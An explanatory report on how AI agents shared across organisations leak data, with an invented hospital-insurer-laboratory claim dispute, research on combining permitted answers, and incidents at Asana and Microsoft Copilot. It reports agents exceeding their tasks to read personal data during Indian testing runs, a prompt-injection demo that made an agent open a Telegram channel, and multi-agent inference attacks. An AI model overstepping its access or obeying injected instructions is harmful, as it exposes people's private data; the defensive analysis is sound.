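# Data Leaks and Label Violations in AI Agent Workflows Shared by Several Organisations

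## The parties, the data and the rules that can be broken

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some now interact with agents that belong to suppliers, customers or partners. A shared workflow is a task that agents acting for two or more organisations carry out together.

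The data in a shared workflow comes with rules. It may carry a label showing how sensitive it is or who may read it. The people it describes may have agreed to only some uses. A contract may limit which organisations can hold it. Agents can break any of these rules while doing the job their owners gave them, with no attacker involved, and the organisation that supplied the data may never find out.

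### Agents, tools and handoffs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, and repeats the cycle. On each pass, the model works from its context, which is all the text it is given to produce its next output. A patient record that the agent fetched in its second step may well still be in the context at the ninth, when the agent writes an email to another company.

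*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists six places where an agent touches data: databases, files, searchable document collections, the agent's own memory, its messages to other agents, and tools, which are outside functions the model can call, such as a database query or a program that sends mail. Data can leak through any of them, and it can leak in the wording of a query or a note saved for later as easily as in the final answer. The survey cites a test of multi-agent systems in which these internal channels raised total exposure well above what the outputs alone showed, so an auditor who reads only the final answers will miss much of the exposure.

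A handoff is a message or file that one agent passes to another. It can be free text or follow a fixed form. Reid and colleagues give an insurance example in which one agent passes another a claim number, a policy number, an incident date, an amount and a list of supporting documents, each in its own field. Software can check such a form before the agent sends it. Free text is much harder to check because it can contain anything that was in the sending model's context. But even with a form, someone can put an entire medical record into the field for supporting documents.

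When one company owns two agents, an administrator can read both agents' logs, set their permissions and stop either of them. No single administrator can do all of this when the agents have different owners. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, point out that there is then no common authority to verify identities, and that each side keeps separate logs under its own retention rules. They also note that a language model mixes its inputs together internally, so text that went in with a source tag comes out without one.

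Workflows of this kind were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding. Some parts already exist, though, such as the insurer Allianz's agents that assess and resolve simple claims.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote their framework for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

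Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent in the system. An internal help desk is a typical case. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under common rules. The rules have two layers: an agreement covering obligations, liability and disputes, and shared technical systems such as message formats and identity checks. The framework compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because an international body sets rules for both. *Open environments* have no central authority. An organisation can either restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or rely on standards that other parties have adopted voluntarily.

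*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that at each higher tier an organisation has less control over the system its agents belong to, and failures become harder to detect, contain and repair.

Real workflows can be hard to place in a tier. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, so two divisions of one hospital group may need federated rules between them. A system can also be in a different tier from the one its owner assumed. If a customer connects an agent to a claims portal that a company built for human users, the system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

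### A disputed claim

In an invented case, a patient faints, and her hospital suspects an inherited heart disease. It orders a genetic test, the heart panel, from an outside laboratory. The laboratory runs the panel twice and bills for both runs. The insurer refuses the second charge as a duplicate. The hospital replies that the first blood sample was unusable.

Each organisation has an agent on the case. The insurer's agent sends the hospital's agent the claim number and the reason for refusal. The hospital's agent finds the order and asks the laboratory's agent what happened to the first sample. The laboratory's agent looks in the sample log, finds a failed quality check and reports it. The hospital's agent forwards that answer, and the insurer's agent approves the payment. The three organisations have signed a data agreement and use one message system, which puts the workflow in the federated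 tier.

One line of a log settles the dispute. The agents, however, can reach a good deal more than that line:

| Holder | Data | Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Test order: date, test code, reason for the repeat | Claim | Hospital, laboratory, insurer |
| Hospital | Psychiatric notes from an earlier admission | Sealed | Hospital's psychiatric team |
| Hospital | General rules on when doctors order each heart test | Open | Anyone |
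| Laboratory | Sample log: arrival, quality checks | Claim | Hospital, laboratory, insurer |
| Laboratory | List of tests billed | Claim | Hospital, laboratory, insurer |
| Laboratory | Result of the heart panel | Clinical | Hospital's heart team, laboratory |
| Insurer | Claim file: amount, reason for refusal | Claim | Hospital, laboratory, insurer |
| Insurer | Fraud-check notes | Internal | Insurer's claims staff |
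| All three | Timeline of the dispute, without the patient's name | Open | Anyone |

A label that lists permitted readers, as in the last column, is called a reader set. The labels don't cover two further rules. The patient has signed a consent form that lets the three organisations, and any companies that help them with the paperwork, use her records only to settle this claim. The contract between the organisations is stricter on one point, since no file from the dispute may go to a fourth organisation.

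### Four kinds of breach

A *label violation* happens when data reaches someone its label excludes. Suppose the hospital's agent, gathering material for the appeal, opens the psychiatric notes and copies a sentence into a draft. A billing clerk who is not on the psychiatric team then reads the draft. Nothing has left the hospital, and the patient agreed to the use of her records for this claim, so the label is the only rule broken.

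In a *consent or purpose violation*, a permitted reader uses the data in a way that the person never agreed to. For example, the insurer's agent receives the test order, as it should, and saves a note of it to memory. Months later, the insurer's pricing agent finds the note and raises the patient's premium. The insurer is in the reader set and the data has not moved to another organisation, but the consent form allowed the data to be used only for the claim, not for setting the premium.

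Data crosses a boundary when it passes from one organisation to another, and a *boundary violation* is a transfer to an organisation that is not allowed to hold the data. In this example, the laboratory's agent uploads the timeline to a document-formatting service run by a fourth company. The timeline is labelled Open and the consent form allows outside help with paperwork, but the contract does not. If the fourth company has signed nothing, the agent has also left the federated tier for an open environment.

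The fourth kind is a *disclosure put together from permitted answers*. The insurer's agent, checking the bill, asks the laboratory's agent which tests it charged for, and the laboratory's agent lists two heart panels and one "variant confirmation". The insurer's agent then asks the hospital's agent when doctors order a variant confirmation, and the hospital's agent replies that they do so only after a heart panel has found a variant linked to disease. Each answer complies with its label, serves the claim and goes to an organisation entitled to have it. From the two answers together, the insurer's agent can work out the test result, which the insurer is not allowed to see, although no message contained it.

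Ko and colleagues describe the same pattern with salaries. A contractor asks one company agent for the highest salary in a department and another agent for the name of the highest-paid person there. Each reply passes its check, because the check covers one agent's request and response at a time. When the two agents belong to different organisations, neither organisation has a record of both questions.

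Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how readily agents give away facts that can be inferred by combining their answers. They split data among several agents so that no single agent held anything sensitive. In one scenario, the first agent could match customer numbers to names, the second could match them to purchases, and the third held insurance claims that linked products to illnesses. An attacking agent that questioned all three could infer that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, agents holding the data whose only safeguard was to reason step by step before replying refused just 31 to 39 per cent of the sensitive queries, depending on the model.

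That figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the experimenters gave the attacker a correct plan of which questions to ask, and the models date from 2025. In one remedy, each defender also estimated what the questioner already knew. Refusals of sensitive queries rose to between 89 and 97 per cent, but success on harmless requests fell from between about 65 and 76 per cent to between 53 and 62 per cent. In a second remedy, the defenders pooled their histories of past questions, and a single vote could block a reply. More harmless requests succeeded this way, but if the defenders belonged to a hospital, an insurer and a laboratory, pooling the histories would itself transfer data between organisations.

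Real breaches will often be of several kinds at once. If the hospital's agent attaches the laboratory's full report to its appeal, instead of the one line from the log, the test result reaches a reader outside its reader set and an organisation that is not allowed to hold it. A check that compares each outgoing file's label with its recipient would stop that attachment, but it would have passed all four cases above. The psychiatric notes never left the hospital, the premium rose long after a proper transfer, the timeline was labelled Open, and each of the two answers was acceptable on its own.

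### Exposure, leakage and harm

The psychiatric notes were a problem even before the clerk read them, because the agent did not need them and might have included them in any later message once they were in its context. This is *exposure*, which means that data is present where it is not needed. *Leakage* is the next stage, when data goes somewhere it is not allowed to go. *Harm* is a bad effect on somebody, such as a higher premium or a lost job. Exposure often does not lead to leakage, and a leaked file may do no harm if the recipient deletes it unread.

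*PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a system that makes an agent review each transfer before making it, lists three forms of leakage. The agent may send the protected fact itself, or more detail than the task needs. It may send an acceptable message to too wide an audience, such as through a calendar entry that a whole department can open. Or it may leave the fact out but include enough surrounding detail for the recipient to guess it. Filters that scan outgoing text have the most trouble with this last form, because the text may contain nothing sensitive.

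Reid and colleagues use two narrower terms. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Context leakage* occurs when data handled for one principal appears in work done for another. For example, if the laboratory's agent serves two hospitals within one context, it might mention a patient of the second hospital when explaining the failed sample to the first. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to free-text handoffs and partly to the fact that developers mostly train language models on conversations with a single user, so the models do not reliably track who is allowed to know what. They cite a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising a meeting leaked private details about 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

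Reid and colleagues call context leakage a *data obligation failure* when it crosses an organisational boundary. The data arrives without the permissions and duties originally attached to it, such as the patient's consent or a promise of confidentiality. In the laboratory's case, the first hospital now holds a fact about a stranger, and nothing in its systems marks that fact as restricted.

Harm can also occur without a leak at any step. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who has the right under national law to withhold the old diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, which has its memory switched on, about fear of the cancer returning. The same chatbot later helps fill in an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer, but it does refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons.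 The survivor submits the form, and the insurer's software assigns a higher risk rating.

KC and colleagues call this a compositional privacy harm and set three conditions for it. Each step must be lawful on its own. Each step must also be necessary, meaning that removing any one would have prevented the outcome. Finally, the chain as a whole must carry information out of the setting in which the person shared it, against the norms of that setting, with a real effect on that person. Each organisation could therefore audit its own step honestly and find nothing wrong. The case is a thought experiment with stated assumptions, so it shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

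### Contextual integrity

The third condition borrows from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum (2004) proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* in response to public surveillance. The theory holds that a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. It places no special value on secrecy itself. A patient tells her doctor things she would not tell her employer, and her privacy is intact as long as that information is shared only in ways that people in a medical setting expect.

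Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Transmission principles include consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale.

In the claim dispute, the laboratory may send the patient's test result to her heart specialist in confidence, but sending it to the insurer on the same terms would be wrong. The laboratory may send the insurer a failed quality check if the patient consents. "The laboratory shares test data with the insurer" could describe either of these flows to the insurer, which is why Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five values. A reader set supplies only some of them, because it ties a type of data to its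 recipients but does not specify the transmission principle.

The raised premium is a harder case for the theory. Nissenbaum defines recipients by role, so a note that passes from claims handling to pricing can count as a flow between two roles within one company. If a single agent does both jobs, the note is put to a new use, but there is no flow to object to. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded.

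Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are sound, but then judges them against the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can justify disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to a public health office.

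Inferred facts may also need more protection than the norms for the original data provide. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. A guest then arrives and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark alone reveals that the guest confessed to murder, but together they do. In the claim dispute, the labels on the billing list and the ordering rules were likewise reasonable for those two files but did not protect the test result.

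Researchers disagree about how well the theory suits agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may work in many settings at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services, so nobody can list the relevant norms beforehand. Some researchers would discard the theory for that reason. The objection is weaker for a workflow such as the claim dispute, where three known parties can write their norms down, though a model may still break them. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another sought it. The holders shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who had no right to it.

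### Why a crossing is hard to undo

If the hospital's agent shows the psychiatric notes to the wrong clerk, the hospital can delete the draft, clear the agent's memory and check its own logs. But if the agent sends the test result to the insurer, the hospital has to ask the insurer to delete it. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility, meaning that the organisation that sent the data cannot reverse the transfer alone and has to rely on the recipient's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the courts. All three depend on people and take longer than the receiving agent, which may act on the data within seconds.

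Even a willing recipient may be unable to comply fully. By the time the hospital's request arrives, the result may be in the insurer's agent's context, in its saved memory, in a log and in a summary that it passed to a colleague's agent. None of the controls that Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed yet meets the duty to delete data already written to an agent's memory. Deletion is harder still if the insurer has used the exchange to train a model. KC and colleagues explain that a trained model need not hold a fact as a separate record that someone could find and erase. The model that wrote the summary may also have reworded the result and dropped its label, so a search for the original file would miss it.

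## How data escapes, with cases from deployed systems

Data sent to another organisation is hard to take back, so anyone setting up a shared workflow needs to know which step causes a leak. That step often comes well before the transfer. If a test result reaches an insurer's agent, the rule protecting it may have stopped being applied two or three steps earlier, when another agent read a record, wrote a summary or copied a file into a different tool.

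Data often leaks without any part of the system malfunctioning. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks between departments of a single company. An agent with access to personnel files passes a detail to an agent in another department because the detail bears on their joint task. Both agents have the right access and are doing their jobs correctly, but the system doesn't restrict what an agent may do with data once it has read it.

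### One context for several principals

The system that stores the data enforces most access rules. When the laboratory's agent requests a sample log, the database checks once that the agent is allowed to read it, then returns the text. Once the text is in the agent's context, nothing distinguishes it from the surrounding text. A laboratory agent that serves two hospitals in one context is allowed to read both hospitals' logs, so every check passes and only the model's judgement prevents a leak.

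Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 framework, argue that the problem grows when agents deal with outside organisations. Inside one company, an agent has to keep one person's information apart from another's. When it works with a partner organisation, it also has to keep its own organisation's private information from that partner. Suppose the hospital's billing office has told its agent that the office would accept half the disputed fee. The agent needs this information to negotiate, but a model that explains its reasoning to the insurer's agent could easily reveal it. A separate context for each hospital would not help, because the secret and the task come from the same principal.

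People also pass on information they shouldn't, but in their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues consider agents more prone to it, partly because agents' competence is erratic.

### Handoffs that carry too much

An agent that writes a free-text message has to guess what the recipient needs, and it can include too little or too much. Reid and colleagues give an example of too little. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain-text sentence that omits the departure airport and the class of seat. The booking agent fills the gaps with the usual answers for an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form, the empty fields would have halted the booking until it had asked the contractor.

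Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues that attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination, which included agents withholding information. A developer who has seen a few such failures will be tempted to have every agent send everything it has, which makes handoffs carry more data than the task needs.

In the claim dispute, the hospital's agent asks what happened to the first sample. The laboratory's agent might helpfully reply in free text that the first sample failed its quality check, so the laboratory repeated the panel, and the second run found a variant. The variant has no bearing on the bill, but if the hospital's agent forwards the whole answer, the insurer gets the test result. A form with fields for the sample number, the date and the outcome of the quality check has no obvious place for the variant.

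Two organisations can also interpret the same field on a form differently. Reid and colleagues point to fields such as "authorised". The hospital might tick that field to record that a doctor ordered the test, while the insurer's agent takes the tick to mean that the patient agreed to release the result.

### Borrowed and inherited permissions

A billing clerk who cannot open a patient's psychiatric notes may be able to get them by asking an agent that has access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

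With several agents, data can leak in two steps. The clerk asks the hospital's billing agent for everything relevant to the appeal. The billing agent has no access to the notes, so it passes the request to a records agent that can read every file in the hospital. The records agent confirms that the request came from another hospital agent and sends the notes. Nothing checks the clerk's own permissions. Reid and colleagues observe that receiving agents tend to treat a request as already approved further up the chain. They locate the risk in systems that do not recheck authority against the principal at each step.

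Authority can also change while a task is running. In another of their examples, a company mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The same could happen with data if the patient withdrew her consent halfway through the dispute and the agents had checked it only on the first day.

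Checking the clerk's permissions at every step would stop the psychiatric notes from leaking if those permissions were correct, but permissions are often too broad. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) begins with a comedy sketch about Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In the sketch, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

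Brenda is fictional, but the permissions problem in the joke is real. According to Microsoft, Copilot only shows people files they already have the right to view. But many employees can view far more than anybody intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot.

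Employees could open the same files before Copilot arrived, but finding them took hours of searching, and few bothered. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that permission systems relied on this difficulty, which does not slow an agent down. He also said that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, and the article gives no number of cases and names no affected company, so the frequency of such leaks is not well supported, although the mechanism is.

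A hospital that gives an insurer's agent an account on its file system risks exposing files it didn't mean to share. If the account belongs to a group that was once granted access to an entire shared drive, the agent can search all of it in seconds.

Agents also find access that nobody meant to give them. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed on 15 October 2026 that agents from more than one AI developer had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which draws on press coverage of the disclosure, reports that the agents got in through exposed credentials and cloud accounts with overly broad roles. They went beyond their assigned tasks and read personal data and confidential business records. CERT-In did not name the developers or the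 organisations.

### Labels that stay behind

Software usually keeps a label in a file's properties or in the records of the platform that holds the file, not in the text itself. A paragraph that an agent copies into an email therefore arrives without a label. When a model summarises the file, the summary is a new text and has no label unless other software assigns one. It is also hard to work out afterwards which label the summary should have had. Ko and colleagues report that methods for tracing a model's output back to particular inputs give only partial answers, and that these get worse when several models work in a chain.

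Screenshots lose their labels in the same way. A database can restrict who opens a customer record, but those restrictions don't apply to a screenshot of it. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported in September that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories. Some exposed customer records, and others exposed unreleased product features.

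Labels also get lost when a company links its files to another supplier's AI tool through a connector. *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, from Microsoft, examines connectors to SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. A user signs in and approves the outside tool, which receives a token that lets it request files on the user's behalf. SharePoint checks the user's permissions before it sends anything, but the outside supplier then holds the content and can store, summarise or redistribute it.

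Some connectors copy files into the outside supplier's index to speed up searches. The copy reflects the permissions at the time of the last synchronisation. If a hospital removes a doctor from the heart team on Monday and the connector next synchronises on Friday, the doctor can still find test results through the outside tool until then. Other connectors avoid this delay by fetching each file on request, but the content still leaves the organisation's systems, and file names or short extracts can leak even when the tool never retrieves the full file.

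In May 2026, Microsoft asked four assistants to summarise SharePoint files under various restrictions. The main differences were these:

| Restriction on the file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Sensitivity label, plus a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read the file | Read the file | Read the file |
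| Label with encryption; user has access | Read the file | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt |
| Label with encryption, plus a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Did not decrypt | Did not decrypt | Decrypted a preview |
| Label with encryption that forbids extracting content; file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |
| Site restricted to a group that excludes the user | Refused | No access | No access | Gave a summary from search data |

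Microsoft was comparing its own product with its competitors', and the second row is less damning than it looks. The policy in that test blocks processing by Copilot, so it is not surprising that it did not stop other companies' tools. Still, an administrator who had applied the label and the policy might well have believed that no AI tool could read the file. Encryption worked better than the policy because a tool that cannot decrypt a file cannot read it, whether or not the tool checks the label. But encryption failed in two of the products when the user already had the file open.

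### Asana's shared connector, 2025

Asana is an online service that companies use to manage projects. It stores many customers' data on shared systems and relies on software to keep each customer's data separate. On 1 May 2025, it released a connector that let AI products such as ChatGPT and Copilot search and manage a customer's projects. The connector used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

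Asana's connector had a bug that could expose one company's information to users at another. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company that reviewed the incident, the bug appears to have been present since the first release. Asana discovered it on 4 June, almost five weeks after that release, then took the connector offline and fixed the code. Status notices reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) mentioned only "maintenance". Asana wrote to affected customers on 16 June and restored the connector the next day, but each customer had to reconnect manually.

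TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. The information at risk included project and team details, discussions and uploaded files, although each user's access scope limited what the connector could return. Asana notified every customer with at least one connector user, so the figure may count companies that had used the connector rather than companies whose data appeared elsewhere.

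Asana said that the fault did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data, so the incident is a confirmed exposure but not a confirmed leak. Customers could request logs of their users' activity to find out more. Asana could repair its own code within days, but it had to ask about a thousand other organisations to look through what they had received and delete anything that belonged to someone else.

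Asana blamed a bug in its code and promised customers a fuller account on request. Adversa AI, a security vendor, guessed that the connector stored earlier responses and reused them without checking again which customer was asking. This would explain how data could reach the wrong customer even if the original permission check worked, but it has not been confirmed.

The connector failed to keep customers' data separate. No classification label was involved, and a more careful labelling scheme would not have helped, because a project plan might be open to every employee of the company that wrote it and still be something no other company should see.

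### Copilot and the confidential label, 2026

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label emails and documents as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that stops software from processing or sending certain content. One such policy keeps labelled items away from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of how this should work, using a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

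On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising labelled emails it should have excluded. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, numbered CW1226324, attributed this to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Labelled emails in other folders do not appear to have been affected. By 10 February a fix was reaching customers, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by 24 February. Office365ITPros questioned how testing had missed the fault, given that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, and noted that Microsoft had not explained whether the error had always existed or was introduced by a later change.

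Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* notes that Microsoft did not say how many organisations or people were affected, though it classed the matter as an "advisory", which usually means a limited impact. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that Copilot could read whole threads, including other people's messages quoted in a reply. This is a reasonable presumption, since a sent reply often contains the email it answers.

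In its defence, Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This is plausible, because the emails were in the user's own folders and the user had written them. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because although the policies still existed, Copilot was not following them for two folders.

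The distinction matters because the policy, unlike an ordinary access rule, is there to keep an email's text out of the model's context, even when the user wrote the email. From that context, the text could pass into a summary without a label. Suppose a hospital lawyer has drafted a confidential email about the disputed claim and asks Copilot for a short update to send to the insurer. If Copilot uses a sentence from the draft, the insurer receives it with nothing to mark it as confidential. Nobody has reported this happening, but it is the kind of accident the policy is meant to prevent.

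The two incidents call for different checks. A test that tried to reach one customer's files from another customer's account could have found Asana's fault, but it would have missed Microsoft's because no email needed to leave its author's account. To find Microsoft's fault, a tester could have put a labelled email in each folder and asked Copilot about it, which would not have revealed Asana's. Asana found its own bug, whereas Microsoft's customers noticed Copilot's behaviour and had to wait thirteen days for the advisory.

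In both cases the customers had done nothing wrong. The faults were in a supplier's code, which customers could neither inspect nor repair. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist quoted in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, concluded that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". This slightly overstates the point, since customers can also limit what they connect, but it is a fair objection to relying on labels alone.

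### Answers that combine

Asana and Microsoft could each fix faulty code, but the salary example from Ko and colleagues has no comparable fault to fix. A contractor learned an individual's pay by combining two replies, one giving a department's highest salary and the other naming its top earner. Company policy was to release only statistical summaries and never reveal an individual's pay, and neither reply disclosed anyone's pay by itself.

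The maximum salary in a department is a summary statistic, but it is also one person's exact salary, and it becomes personal data once it is linked to a name. An average is safer, but it can still reveal what someone earns. Suppose that ten people earn $80,000 on average, and that after one of them leaves, the other nine earn $78,000 on average. The total has fallen from $800,000 to $702,000, so anyone who asked for the average before and after the departure could work out that the person who left earned $98,000.

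Ko and colleagues find that each of the usual protections falls short. Access control can hide a salary table from a contractor but does not stop the contractor from reconstructing entries through a series of questions. Keyword filters let each fragment through because it is harmless on its own. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that no one person's data can be recovered from them, suits fixed releases of data better than a conversation whose answers keep changing.

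The contractor in this hypothetical example is an attacker, but an agent could do the same thing without malicious intent. If the contractor had asked its agent to prepare a staffing budget, both questions would be reasonable, and the agent might put the name and the salary in the same row of a spreadsheet.

### Attackers, and agents on both sides

The real cases above did not depend on an outside attacker. The faults at Asana and Microsoft were programming errors, while the screenshots and the access to Indian systems came from agents carrying out tasks. But attackers can exploit similar weaknesses. John recalls a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made public in June 2025, that made possible what researchers called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that works without the victim opening or clicking anything.

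Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity's research group that used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. The instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection, and a bot then began answering messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. In a shared workflow, this would put an agent in contact with a stranger outside the environment that the partners had agreed on.

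Agents with different owners already meet on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts at prompt injection there in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. This figure does not show how many agents obeyed or whether any data leaked. The platform also had a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become malicious after someone had checked it.

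Neither of the two main incidents involved a full shared workflow. Asana's customers each connected their own AI tools to a common server, but the tools did not work together. Copilot was a single assistant working inside each customer's own account. The screenshots and the Indian cases also concern agents acting without a partner's agent.

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often agents in shared workflows leak data. In 2025, Reid and colleagues expected companies to keep quiet about agent failures to protect their reputations. Some companies may also not report failures because they have not noticed them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Indian organisations could not detect the access on their own, and it was discovered through disclosures from the AI developers and searches by CERT-In.

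## Agreeing labels that mean the same in every organisation

Before organisations connect their agents, they need a list of the data that should pass between them. Without one, nobody can tell a leak from a normal handoff. They also need labels that every partner interprets the same way. This is harder because each organisation usually has its own scheme and, under what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, none can impose its scheme on the others.

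### A map of the intended crossings

A data-flow map has one row for each item that one organisation deliberately sends to another. For the disputed claim, four rows are enough:

| Data | From | To | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim number, amount, reason for refusal | Insurer | Hospital | Claim |
| Order number, question about the first sample | Hospital | Laboratory | Claim |
| Date and outcome of the quality check | Laboratory | Hospital | Claim |
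| Date and outcome of the quality check, reason for the repeat | Hospital | Insurer | Claim |

The heart panel result is not on the map because nobody needs it to settle the bill. The laboratory still reports it to the hospital's heart team through the usual clinical system. If an agent tries to send something that is not on the map, either the agent has made a mistake or the map has a gap, and a person should decide which before the agent sends the data.

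The map should include suppliers too. If the hospital's agent runs on a model that another company hosts, everything in the agent's context goes to that company, including files that the agent opened but never used.

Bhardwaj and Prasad (2019), in *Only Connect, Securely*, observe that organisations usually limit their exchanges to a few "transfer classes" of data, which they name in a memorandum. They also show that exchanges which are sensible individually can be unsafe in combination. In their example, a college's faculty share course material with a university's faculty, and the university's dean of colleges exchanges grade sheets with the college's dean of students. Together, these arrangements let material pass from the college's faculty, through the university, to the college's dean of students, which breaks the college's own rules. Checking the map row by row would miss this, so the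 partners have to trace where each item can go after it arrives.

The organisations also have to agree on how to handle labels in practice. The organisation HL7 publishes standards for exchanging health records. Its *Security Labels*, part of a draft of its next release, lists what a local agreement should settle, including which labels the partners may use, who has to apply them, and what a system should do with a label it doesn't recognise. The last item is easy to forget, and a cautious answer is to hold the file unread and ask the sender.

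### Kinds of label

Ranked levels are the most familiar kind of label. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy*, a guide to labelling health records, has six: unrestricted, low, moderate, normal, restricted and very restricted. The top level is for cases such as the record of a stalking victim. Software can compare two levels instantly, but a level doesn't identify who may read the record. The psychiatric notes and the heart result might both be "restricted", even though different teams may read them. HL7 therefore lets users add unranked tags, for example to mark a sensitive topic or name the care team that may open the record.

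Two organisations can also use the same levels but assign different ones to the same data. HL7's guide gives the example of HIV data, which is "normal" under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, but "restricted" under some state laws. The guide therefore calls it critical that a label identify the policy behind it.

Reader sets, like those in the claim dispute, avoid the problem by naming the readers, but they take more upkeep. Doctors join and leave the heart team, so the laboratory needs either a current list of members or a way to ask the hospital for one.

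A handling code sets out what a recipient may do with data. HL7 has codes that require deletion after use or forbid passing the data on. Security teams use a simpler set, the Traffic Light Protocol, when they warn each other about attacks. FIRST (2022), an international forum of such teams, publishes the current version. According to the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024), a recipient may not share RED information outside the exchange in which it arrived. AMBER information may go to people who need it, both in the recipient's organisation and among those who rely on that organisation for security information. AMBER+STRICT information must stay inside the organisation. GREEN information may circulate within a community, and CLEAR information may go to anyone.

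According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, people were informally adding the "strict" condition to AMBER before FIRST made it official. Some of the other terms are still loosely defined. CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* describes a community as sharing goals, practices and informal trust, and says it can be as broad as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. An analyst can usually judge who belongs to it, but partners who connect agents should replace "community" with a list of organisations.

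Even so, a handling code could have helped in the claim dispute. If the hospital had sent the timeline as AMBER+STRICT, the laboratory's agent would have had a clear rule against uploading it to the formatting company. FIRST does not intend the protocol as a formal classification scheme or source of encryption rules, so organisations would have to use it with other labels.

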